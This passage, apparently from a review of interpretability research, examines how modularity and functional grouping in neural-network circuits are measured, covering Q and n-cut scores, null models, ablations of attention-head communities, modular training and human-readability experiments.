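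Researchers should therefore repeat a method with different random seeds and reasonable changes to its settings, then report both the number of roles and how well the groupings agree across runs. For ADAG, the settings include k and the threshold for including a neuron. For probe prompting, they include the test sentences, since a different set could change both the roles and their names.

Comparing circuits across prompts is harder because the features change. If the model answers a question about Dallas and one about Oakland in the same way, the two circuits should have the same roles, but one uses features for Texas and the other uses features for California. A stability test would have to match groups of features by what they do, and it should also find a different set of roles when the task is different.

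### Automated scores and human readers

High scores for individual groups don't show that a method has found the right number of them. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, the wrong options come only from features that the method left ungrouped, not from other supernodes. So if the method split one "Texas" supernode into two nearly identical ones, the scores might not fall, even though a reader would have an extra group to learn and might wonder how the two differ.

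Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model each describe the inputs and outputs of eight hand-made supernodes. Another language model then used the descriptions to predict the numbers in the attribution profiles. For inputs, the predictions had an average correlation with the true values of 0.78 using the expert's descriptions and 0.77 using the first model's. For outputs, the figures were 0.65 and 0.81. The first model had an advantage because Arora and colleagues generated 20 of its descriptions for each supernode and kept the one with the best score.

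These tests measure how much information a description gives to a language model, not how hard the circuit is for a person to understand. An experiment could test that by showing people the same circuit divided into five, eight or eleven groups. Some participants should get random groups of the same sizes, because a diagram with fewer boxes might feel easier to understand even if the boxes are meaningless.

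## How is modularity measured?

Modularity concerns groups of components that connect mostly to one another, which network scientists call modules or communities. The automatic methods instead group components that do similar things. Q and the normalized cut are two common scores for how well a graph divides into modules.

### Scoring two triangles

Suppose a graph consists of two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by an edge between C and D. It has seven edges and an obvious division into two groups.

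Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced the score Q for a given division:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of edges in the graph, l is the number inside the group, and d is the number of edge ends at the group's nodes. The second term, (d/2L)², is about the share of edges we would expect inside the group if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the 2L ends at random. In a weighted graph, sums of weights replace these counts.

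Each triangle has three of the seven edges and seven of the 14 edge ends, so Q = 2(3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives 0, because the actual and expected shares of edges inside the group are both 1. Giving each node its own group gives −0.17.

The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how much of each group's edge weight leaves the group:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group) / (total edge weight at the group's nodes)

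One of the seven edge ends in each triangle belongs to the edge between C and D, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7 ≈ 0.29. A lower n-cut is better. Some papers halve this sum, which gives 0.14.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) interprets the version without the half as a probability. If one of the k groups is chosen at random, and then one of its edge ends is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, the probability that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by k. For the triangles, this is 1/7.

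If all k groups have the same total edge weight, modularity Q and n-cut are related by Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k. If the totals differ, the two scores can favour different divisions.

### Finding the groups

Both scores apply to a division that someone has already chosen. Finding the best division is computationally hard, so researchers use approximate methods.

The Louvain method, from Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, searches for a division with a high Q:

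1. Put every node in its own group.
2. Go through the nodes one at a time. Calculate how Q would change if the node moved into each neighbour's group, and make the best move if it raises Q. Repeat until no move helps.
3. Replace each group with a single node, add up the edge weights between groups, and keep the weight inside each group as a loop on its new node. Return to step 2, and stop when Q no longer rises.

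In the triangle graph, C could start by joining A, B or D. Joining A or B raises Q by 0.082, but joining D raises it by only 0.051, because D has more edges, so an edge to it is less surprising. The method stops at the two triangles, because merging them would lower Q from 0.36 to 0. Blondel and colleagues used it to divide a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes. The order in which the method visits the nodes can change the result, although it had little effect on Q in their preliminary tests.

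Spectral clustering looks for a low n-cut instead, and the researcher has to choose the number of groups, k:

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A and each node's total weight as a diagonal matrix D, then calculate I − D⁻¹A.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, so together they give each node k coordinates.
3. Group nodes with nearby coordinates, using the standard k-means algorithm.

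With k = 2, we use the first two eigenvectors of the triangle graph. The first gives every node the same value. The second gives A to F the values 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1, which separates the triangles. ADAG also uses spectral clustering, but applies it to a table of how similarly neurons behave, while we apply it to the connections to find modules.

### High scores without modules

Newman and Girvan point out that their algorithms always return some division, even of a random graph. They report that networks with strong community structure typically have a Q between 0.3 and 0.7, and *Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks* suggests that values above about 0.3 indicate significant structure.

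Random graphs can easily pass that threshold. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) considers a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge, so the average node has about four. Such a graph can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 internal edges each, although a random division would put only about eight edges in each group. The Q of the first division is 7 × 36/400 − 1/7 ≈ 0.49.

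The chance term in Q doesn't prevent this, because it corrects only for the number of edges expected inside a group chosen in advance. A search tests an enormous number of possible groups and keeps those that happen to have extra edges.

Sparse graphs are the most likely to get high modularity scores by chance. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reports that the highest Q in a random graph is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the average number of edges per node. Cutting that average from 16 to 4 should therefore about double the score. A stricter pruning threshold, which removes more edges, could make a circuit's graph look more modular even if the remaining edges had no modular arrangement.

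Long chains also have a high Q. If we cut an unbranched chain of 100 nodes into ten equal segments, about 90% of its edges fall inside a segment, and Q is about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But the boundaries are arbitrary, since shifting them all by three nodes would give nearly the same score. A high Q may therefore mean only that a circuit is deep and narrow.

A division's score can be tested by randomizing the graph many times, running the same search on every version, and comparing the real score with the resulting scores. This is fairer than comparing the division with random divisions of the same graph, which McDiarmid and Skerman warn against because a random division into two or more groups has a negative expected Q, so almost any search will beat it.

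### What the randomized graph should preserve

A null model determines which properties of the real graph the randomized versions keep. If they don't keep a neural network's layer structure, the layers themselves can look like modules.

A layered network can have a positive Q even when nothing distinguishes the nodes within each layer. One example is a network of four layers with two nodes each, where every node connects to both nodes in the next layer. If we group the first two layers together and the last two together, eight of the 12 edges fall inside a group, and Q is 8/12 − 1/2 ≈ 0.17. With 12 such layers in three blocks of four, Q is about 0.48. Q is positive because the usual chance term allows edges between any two nodes, including nodes in the same layer or at opposite ends of the network, so it predicts fewer edges between neighbouring layers than the network has.

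Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, designed a null model for this situation. It randomizes the edges but preserves the number entering and leaving each node and the order of the layers, so every edge still runs in the permitted direction. In the four-layer network, the expected number of edges between each pair of nodes under this model equals the actual number, so Q is zero for every division.

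Speidel and colleagues tested citation networks and other graphs without cycles, and found that ignoring the order of the nodes still produced groups that were nearly optimal by their measure. A researcher could therefore find groups with an ordinary method such as Louvain and use the layered null model only to judge the score.

| Null model | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Random graph (Guimerà and colleagues) | Number of nodes and chance of an edge |
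| Chance term in Q (Newman and Girvan) | Each node's expected number of edges |
| Layered model (Speidel and colleagues) | Each node's incoming and outgoing edges, and the order of the layers |
| Weight shuffle (Filan and colleagues) | The set of weights between each pair of neighbouring layers |
| Shuffle of non-zero weights (Filan and colleagues) | The same, plus which nodes have an edge between them |

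Randomized versions of an attribution graph probably need a further restriction, that no edge runs from a later token to an earlier one. Information moves only forwards through the text, as well as upwards through the layers, so a graph with such an edge would not be a possible circuit.

Both modularity measures also assume that edge weights are not negative. If a node has one edge of +1 and another of −1, its total weight is zero, and the formulas treat it as if it had no connections. Filan and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values. In a circuit, a connection that raises a score then counts the same as one that lowers it by the same amount.

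### The resolution limit

Even in a graph with clear modules, the partition with the highest Q may not match them. Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrate this in *Resolution limit in community detection* with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all connected to one another, and a single edge to the next group. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighboring groups into 15 pairs gives 0.888.

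This happens because the chance term depends on the size of the whole graph. Merging two groups raises Q if they have more edges between them than d₁d₂/2L, the number expected by chance. Each group in the ring has 22 edge ends and the graph has 330 edges, so the expected number is 22 × 22/660 ≈ 0.73, and a single edge between two groups is enough for merging them to raise Q. For the two triangles on their own, the expected number is 7 × 7/14 = 3.5, so they stay separate.

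Louvain provides some protection because it records the groups from every round. On this ring, Blondel and colleagues found the 30 groups after the first round and the 15 pairs after the second. Adding a parameter can also shift the limit, but Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues note that no known principle determines its value (*Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*). They also doubt that any single setting can find all the modules when their sizes vary widely.

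The highest Q is fairly stable when a few edges change. According to a theorem that McDiarmid and Skerman cite, deleting a share s of the edges changes it by less than 2s. In the simplified indirect-object circuit, losing one of the 13 edges raised the number of roles from five to nine, but it would change the highest Q by less than 0.16. The best division can change much more, since one edge may decide whether two groups merge, so the value of Q is more reliable than the particular groups behind it.

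### Are trained networks modular?

Filan and colleagues turned trained image classifiers into graphs. In their MLPs, each neuron, including the input pixels and outputs, was a node, and each edge's weight was the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons it connected. The graphs left out the biases and didn't depend on input data. In convolutional networks (CNNs), the nodes were channels, which are sets of neurons that apply the same filter across an image.

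One study divided each network's graph into 12 clusters with spectral clustering and calculated the n-cut. It then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, clustered each shuffled version the same way, and compared the n-cuts with the original's.

The main MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Some were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or with L1 or L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. Filan and colleagues pruned the networks by setting more and more weights to zero as training continued, until 90% were zero. The table gives averages over five networks.

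| Training | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the standard networks by 1.14, but it also lowered the n-cut of their shuffled versions by 0.98, so most of the apparent gain came from having fewer edges. Dropout had a more convincing effect, tripling the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffles from 0.30 to 0.90. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, explains that dropout might instead have been expected to reduce clustering by spreading each neuron's connections more widely.

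Even the most clusterable of these networks were not very modular. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 clusters means that, on average, about 70% of the edge weight attached to a cluster's neurons connects them to neurons in other clusters. If the clusters had equal total weights, Q would be about 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the shuffled versions.

The low n-cut for L1 after shuffling may reflect another weakness. When Filan and colleagues used L2 regularization, they sometimes got n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. They judged these scores misleading and retrained the networks until the problem went away. Shuffling the very uneven weights that L1 produces may have had a similar effect.

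The effects also varied between architectures. VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of CNNs, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs.

| Network | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN on MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 |
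| Inception-V3 on ImageNet | 2.906 | 2.938 |

Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but its n-cut is only about 1% below that of its shuffles, so nearly all of its clustering comes from the architecture. ResNet-50's n-cut is only 1.4% below the average of its shuffles, but this is about 60 standard deviations because the shuffles hardly vary. A significance test therefore isn't enough, and papers should also report the size of the difference.

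The results also depend on the number of clusters, k. For pruned MNIST networks without dropout, the average n-cut was 0.33 with two clusters, 2.00 with four and 7.14 with ten, so raw scores for different values of k aren't comparable. Most or all of the networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffled version with four, seven or ten clusters, but none did with two.

Two further experiments suggest that how a network compares with its shuffles depends partly on what it has learned. When Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on more randomly labeled random images than the networks could memorize, the pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the set was small enough to memorize, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every shuffle. In the second experiment, each image contained two digits side by side. When the task was to add the digits, which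 a network could do by processing each half separately, the pruned networks' n-cut was 0.72 below that of their shuffles. When both digits were the same and the task was to name the digit, the difference was 0.11. With pictures of clothing, the differences for the two tasks were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35.

The weight shuffle is a flawed null model because it doesn't preserve each neuron's total weight. Some of the difference between trained and shuffled networks could therefore come from a few neurons having unusually strong connections. Shuffling only the non-zero weights partly addresses this by keeping each neuron's number of connections. In the examples that Filan and colleagues tested this way, the trained networks still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled ones.

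### Modules and roles

Nodes in the same module connect densely to one another, while nodes with the same role do the same job and may not connect at all. The simplified indirect-object circuit has two parallel chains, P1 → N1 → H1 → M1 and P2 → N2 → H2 → M2, and a duplicate-token head, D, that feeds both H1 and H2. Without the input and output, the circuit has nine heads and eight edges.

| Division | Share of edges inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
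|---|---|---|---|
| By chain: {P1, N1, H1, M1, D}, {P2, N2, H2, M2} | 0.875 | 0.508 | 0.37 |
| By role: {P1, P2}, {D}, {N1, N2}, {H1, H2}, {M1, M2} | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

No head connects to another with the same role, so the division by role scores worse than putting all the heads in one group. It is still more useful for learning what the heads do, while the division by chain is more useful for finding which heads could be studied separately.

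*Community detection in networks* (Fortunato and Hric, 2016) describes finding communities as an ill-defined problem, because researchers don't agree on what a community is. It also notes that groups can follow patterns other than dense connection. Regular equivalence, for example, groups nodes by the roles they connect to. A circuit with a low Q may therefore still have useful groups.

### Scoring a circuit or the whole network

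A network can be highly modular even if none of its circuits are. Suppose the ring of 30 groups is a network and each task uses one group. The network's highest Q is 0.888. But each group's highest Q is 0, because every node in it connects to every other, so each task's circuit would appear to have no modules. A reader might easily find the right part of this network but still struggle to understand it.

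The resolution limit can also cause the reverse. If the two triangles are the whole graph, the division with the highest Q separates them. If they belong to a larger graph but have no edges to the rest of it, the division with the highest Q always merges them once the graph has 25 or more edges in total. For two equal groups with one edge between them and one edge each to the rest of the graph, Fortunato and Barthélemy put the limit at √(L/2) internal edges per group, which is about 127 for GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges. The whole indirect-object circuit that Nainani and colleagues started from had 110 edges, so a search for the highest Q in the full graph could easily miss any modules inside it.

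The scores also use different connections. In the full graph, a head's total includes its edges to components unrelated to the task, which changes how many edges we expect by chance. Filan and colleagues' graphs contain every connection the weights allow, whereas a circuit contains only those that mattered on a set of prompts. We therefore can't infer from their results whether the circuits inside those networks are modular.

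A circuit also needs its own null model. The randomized versions should preserve the layers and each node's number of connections, and should keep every node on a path from input to output. A circuit search would normally discard a node that can't affect the answer, so comparing a real circuit with graphs full of such nodes could make it look unusual for reasons unrelated to modularity.

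## Do clusters in the graph perform separate functions?

A group of components can be densely connected without having its own function. Modularity scores measure only the connections, so researchers test for separate functions by ablating a whole group and measuring which of the network's abilities get worse. If a group has its own function, removing it should damage that function much more than removing other components does, and should damage other functions much less. Researchers have tested the first prediction more often than the second.

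### Clusters of neurons in image classifiers

In an early set of tests, Hod, Filan and colleagues (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) grouped the neurons of image classifiers by spectral clustering, using either the weights between neurons or the correlations between their activations. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

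They called a group important if removing it lowered the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons responded to the same thing. To compare a group's importance with that of the random groups, they ranked it among all 20 by how much damage its removal did. They converted the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, which is low when removing the real group did more damage than removing the random ones, and averaged −log p over all groups in the network. By chance, this average would be 0.98. They also compared the amount of damage with the random average, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means no difference.

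| Network (clusters from weights, whole network) | Average of −log p (chance 0.98) | Amount of damage (chance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small CNN on MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

The two columns disagree because the logarithm gives most weight to the groups that did the most damage. If three of a network's ten groups do more damage than all their random counterparts, and the other seven do less than all of theirs, the average of −log p is 1.12, which is above chance even though most of the groups are unusually unimportant. The clustering therefore found some important groups in every network, but in the small CNN and the CIFAR-10 network, the average group mattered less than a random one.

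To test coherence, Hod and colleagues searched for a single image that would activate a whole group strongly. This worked better for clusters than for random groups in most conditions. The largest differences were for clusters based on activations in the CIFAR-10 network, with scores of 1.33 and 1.38 on the same 0-to-2 scale. These differences are partly a result of the clustering method, because neurons whose activations rise and fall together should be easy to activate with one image. Clusters based on weights don't have this advantage, and their scores on the two ImageNet VGG networks were only 1.04 to 1.10.

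The clusters did not specialize in particular classes, since removing one usually harmed the different classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. The clusters may instead detect features that many classes share, but the tests can't identify those features. Hod and colleagues recommend the tests only as a way to choose which clusters to study. They also split the clusters by layer, so they never removed a whole module that spanned several layers.

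### A community of heads that copies text

Wang removed a whole multi-layer community in his communication map of GPT-2 small. To build the map, he started with the model's 28,512 possible connections between heads, counting key, query and value composition separately. He kept the 1,051 with unusually high composition scores for their type and layer separation. He linked two heads if at least one connection between them was kept, and weighted the link by the number kept. The resulting graph was connected, with 133 heads and 717 links. The Louvain method divided it into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a Q of 0.283.

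That Q alone is not evidence of modules, because a random graph of the same density should also reach about 0.30. The average head has about 11 links, and the estimate is extrapolated from the Q of 0.49 for a random graph with four links per node. It is rough because it ignores the weights and the order of the layers. Randomized versions of the actual graph would give a better estimate.

Other results suggest that the communities aren't arbitrary. Wang ran the Louvain method with ten random seeds, and the first division had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84 with the other nine. The model's five strongest induction heads all fell in the same community every time. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, this would happen in about 0.2% of divisions. Each community spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so the communities aren't simply blocks of neighbouring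 layers.

The community with the induction heads has 30 members and mixes several roles, since it also includes a previous-token head and two of the three name movers.

Wang measured copying by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Because the first block is random, the model can predict only the second, by copying from the first. Its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second. The difference, 12.40 nats, is the benefit of copying. He then ablated sets of heads by fixing their outputs at average values, and compared each set with five random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer.

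| Heads ablated | Number | Copying benefit lost | Median for random sets | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Other members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Wang chose this community for its induction heads, and removing those five alone destroyed 60.8% of the benefit, which makes the result for the whole community less surprising. The result for the other 25 heads is more informative, because removing them destroyed 72.9% of the benefit, while removing random sets of the same size typically destroyed 2.8%.

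These 25 heads seem to back one another up. Removing the previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the benefit and removing the other 24 destroyed 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. The 24 probably include heads that can take over from the previous-token head, like inputs to an OR gate. A researcher who ablated one head at a time could easily miss them. The 13.5% may mean little, since removing one of the random sets matched to those 24 heads destroyed 36.1%.

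Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The random heads in this table come from outside the community and don't match its layers.

| Model | Heads in community | Lost without community | Lost without five induction heads | Lost without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 60.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 3.6% | 23.9% |
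| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 41.3% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first. GPT-2 medium gives the clearest support, because removing its five strongest induction heads barely affected copying, while removing the community almost eliminated it. The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence, since removing random heads also did a lot of damage. In Pythia 2.8B, copying survived the removal of 443 heads from outside the community, which suggests real separation. But the community contains 43% of the model's heads, so finding it would hardly reduce how much there is to study.

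### What the other communities do

Wang ablated only the community whose function he already knew. A full test in GPT-2 small would match one ability to each of the five communities, then measure all five abilities after removing each community in turn. If the communities have separate functions, removing one should damage its matched ability much more than the other four. The copying experiment gives one of the 25 results needed for this test.

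The other results might not be as clean. Removing the copying community raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats. Some of this must come from lost copying, because ordinary text also repeats phrases, but the two name movers suggest that the community has other functions too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that circuits of whole components weren't specific to one task.

Copying also depends on components outside the community. Ablating the 1,000 MLP neurons with the strongest connections to the induction heads removed 19.5% of the copying benefit in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.1% for random neurons.

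Another of Wang's experiments shows that removing something other than a module can also cause a large loss of copying. He found the ten directions of the residual stream that the model's heads, embeddings and output layer use most overall, and selected the two most strongly associated with a token's position. Deleting these two directions, out of 768 in GPT-2 small, destroyed 92.3% of the copying benefit, while deleting two random directions destroyed 0.2%. The loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats, about three times as much as when he removed the community. Heads in any community can read and write these directions. An ablation therefore shows that an ability depends on what was removed, but the ability may depend equally on other parts of the model.

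### Clusters of heads that are active together

Another way to find groups is to look for heads that are active on the same inputs. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, recorded each head's largest attention weight on each of 2,000 examples and counted the head as active when that weight was above the head's median. Xu then fitted a model that predicts whether each head is active from the states of all the others, and applied spectral clustering to the strengths of these dependencies.

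For each test, Xu chose one cluster, favouring those that were well separated and contained heads of a single known type. He set the outputs of its heads to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing each of five random sets of the same size. He tested two ordinary transformers and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random heads |
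|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated synthetic text | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, repeated synthetic text | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 in layers 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 in layers 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Xu counts the last test as a failure and the first four as passes, though he calls the second a weak one. The synthetic tests provide little evidence about copying, because OLMo 1B gave the right token only 1% of the time even before the ablation. The strongest result is for OLMo on natural text, where removing ten heads reduced accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. However, those heads are all in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. For the synthetic tests, the random heads came from the same layers as the cluster. The paper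 doesn't describe such matching for natural text, so the position of the heads could explain some of the difference.

The result for Pythia on natural text depends on the measure. The loss hardly changed, but the correct token's logit fell by 3.0, which Xu interprets as evidence that later layers partly made up for the missing heads. A simpler possible explanation is that every logit fell by 3.0, which would not change the model's predictions because they depend only on the differences between logits. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter.

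In OLMoE, the heads formed no recognizable clusters on natural text until Xu divided the examples by which MLP blocks the model had used. In one of the four resulting sets, the clusters matched the known head types better than in any of ten random divisions. But removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions, and did so more on the other examples than on those where Xu had found it. Xu concludes that a cluster is only a candidate circuit until an ablation confirms it.

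Even the successful ablations show only that removing certain heads makes predictions worse. They don't show which ability those heads support, so they can't establish that the clusters have separate functions. The clusters also depend heavily on the input. For the same model, the adjusted Rand index between clusters from synthetic and natural text was between 0.00 and 0.15, which is close to chance. The communities in the communication map don't depend on the input, because Wang calculated them from the weights alone.

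### Functions that share parts

All these methods put each component in only one group. If two functions share a component, the clustering must either assign it to one function's group or combine both functions into one group. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) avoided this in *Circuit Compositions* by starting from the functions and finding a separate circuit for each. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations, then searched for the smallest set of neuron activations that could perform each operation while the rest were fixed at their average values.

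Most pairs of circuits shared between 20% and 30% of the activations that appeared in either circuit. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, because the circuits are large. The largest kept 39% of the model's activations, and two random sets of that size would share about 24%. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end shared more with each other, between 36% and 42%. In these pairs, about 60% of the smaller circuit was also in the larger one, compared with at most 39% for random sets.

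Overlap was a poor guide to what a circuit could do, since those three circuits did worse on other operations than most circuits did. The circuit for repeating a string twice could also copy it once with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit couldn't repeat it. The copying circuit was the smallest of the ten, and the others largely contained it. Dividing the circuits into separate modules would misrepresent this arrangement, because copying is part of several other functions.

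Scores on related tasks can exaggerate how much circuits have in common. On the swap task, the similarity between the copying circuit's output and the full model's was 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1. But swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so copying gives the right answer everywhere else. At the positions where the two tasks have different answers, the similarity was 0.01.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could perform "echo", which writes the last symbol twice, turning "abc" into "abcc". The combined circuit performed it with 78% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. But the full model can already echo, and the combined circuit contains more of the full model than either part does. Adding random activations to the repeating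 circuit, in the same number as the reversing circuit adds, would show how much of the improvement comes from size alone.

Combining circuits also caused interference. The reversing circuit was up to 96% accurate at reversing strings, but its combination with the swapping circuit was only 45% accurate. If the two were independent modules, adding one shouldn't have disrupted the other so much.

### Training networks to be modular

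A different training objective might produce clean modules even if ordinary training doesn't. Filan and colleagues tried adding a term to the objective to reward clusterability, and also tried starting from weights that already formed clusters. In MLPs, these methods made networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. They hoped such networks would be easier to interpret, but they measured success by how well the graph divided into clusters.

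Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took a less direct approach called brain-inspired modular training. In a brain, long connections cost energy and space, so neurons that communicate often tend to be close together. An ordinary network has no such cost, because its neurons have no positions. Liu and colleagues gave each neuron a position on a plane, with one row for each layer, and minimized

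prediction error + λ Σ (length of connection × |weight|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They applied a similar penalty to the biases. For one set of experiments, a connection straight to the next row had a length of 0.1, while one that also crossed the full width of the network had a length of about 2.1. A weight of the same size therefore cost 21 times as much on the longer connection. If horizontal distance cost nothing, the penalty would be ordinary L1 regularization.

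Gradient descent changes the weights but can't move a neuron to a better position. Every 200 steps, the method therefore swaps pairs of neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, if trading places would shorten their connections. A swap changes neither the network's output nor its graph, since the same neurons still have the same connections, so it has no immediate effect on Q or n-cut. But it makes the drawing of the network tidier and changes which weights the penalty discourages afterwards.

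In tests on small problems, one network had to compute two formulas with different inputs, and it split into two parallel parts with no visible connection between them. Another had to calculate √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). Its third hidden layer had only one active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the square root. A third network learned to combine permutations of four objects and used nine active units to represent each permutation. This agrees with group theory, in which these permutations can be represented as 3 × 3 matrices, each with nine entries.

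Sparsity alone doesn't seem to explain the modularity. On one regression problem, L1 regularization produced a fairly sparse network without clear modules, and its error was higher than with the full method. The full method usually reduced performance only slightly, with accuracy on MNIST falling from 98.5% to 98.0%. But on two of the three formula tasks, the error rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though it stayed low in absolute terms. All the experiments used networks small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours, so it's unclear whether the method would work on a language model.

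Liu and colleagues judged interpretability mainly by drawing the networks and looking for structure. They drew each weight as a line, with thicker lines for larger weights, so small weights were present but too thin to see. They also examined what individual neurons represented and removed some parts to see what happened, but they didn't test whether other people could understand the networks faster or predict their behaviour better.

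A clear drawing of a network's modules can mislead readers about whether the network needs all of them. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The trained network had three visibly separate modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but such a vote should usually survive the loss of one voter out of three. Each module probably supplied information that the other two lacked.

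## What makes rules, programs and diagrams hard for people to follow?

The work on shorter paths and modular networks didn't test readers, but psychologists and software engineers have tested readers on other structured objects, such as charts, computer programs and sets of rules. Some experiments varied a property close to composition depth or the number of roles. Others measured the structure of existing programs and checked whether it predicted difficulty better than length did.

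### Rules that define new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people short sets of rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. The rules linked situations to the foods an alien would like, or symptoms to the medicines it needed, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed responses from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions.

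Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation, they chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked someone else's choice. In counterfactual questions, they worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the choice was right. This is similar to predicting the effect of an ablation.

The rule sets varied in length, in how often the same facts appeared, and in how many new concepts they introduced. For example, several rules might depend on the alien being "rainy-day sleepy", meaning that it is raining and the alien is tired. A rule set could define this phrase on its own line and reuse it, or write out the full condition each time.

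| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra difficulty rating (1 to 5), food | Extra difficulty rating, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
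| One more repetition of each fact | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

New concepts slowed people most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine. The number of concepts had a statistically significant effect on time in both settings, while repetition had no significant effect in either. Length had a significant effect in only one setting, which was medicine according to the reported p-values but food according to the paper's text. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper on these experiments, also found that each new concept added more time than each unit of length.

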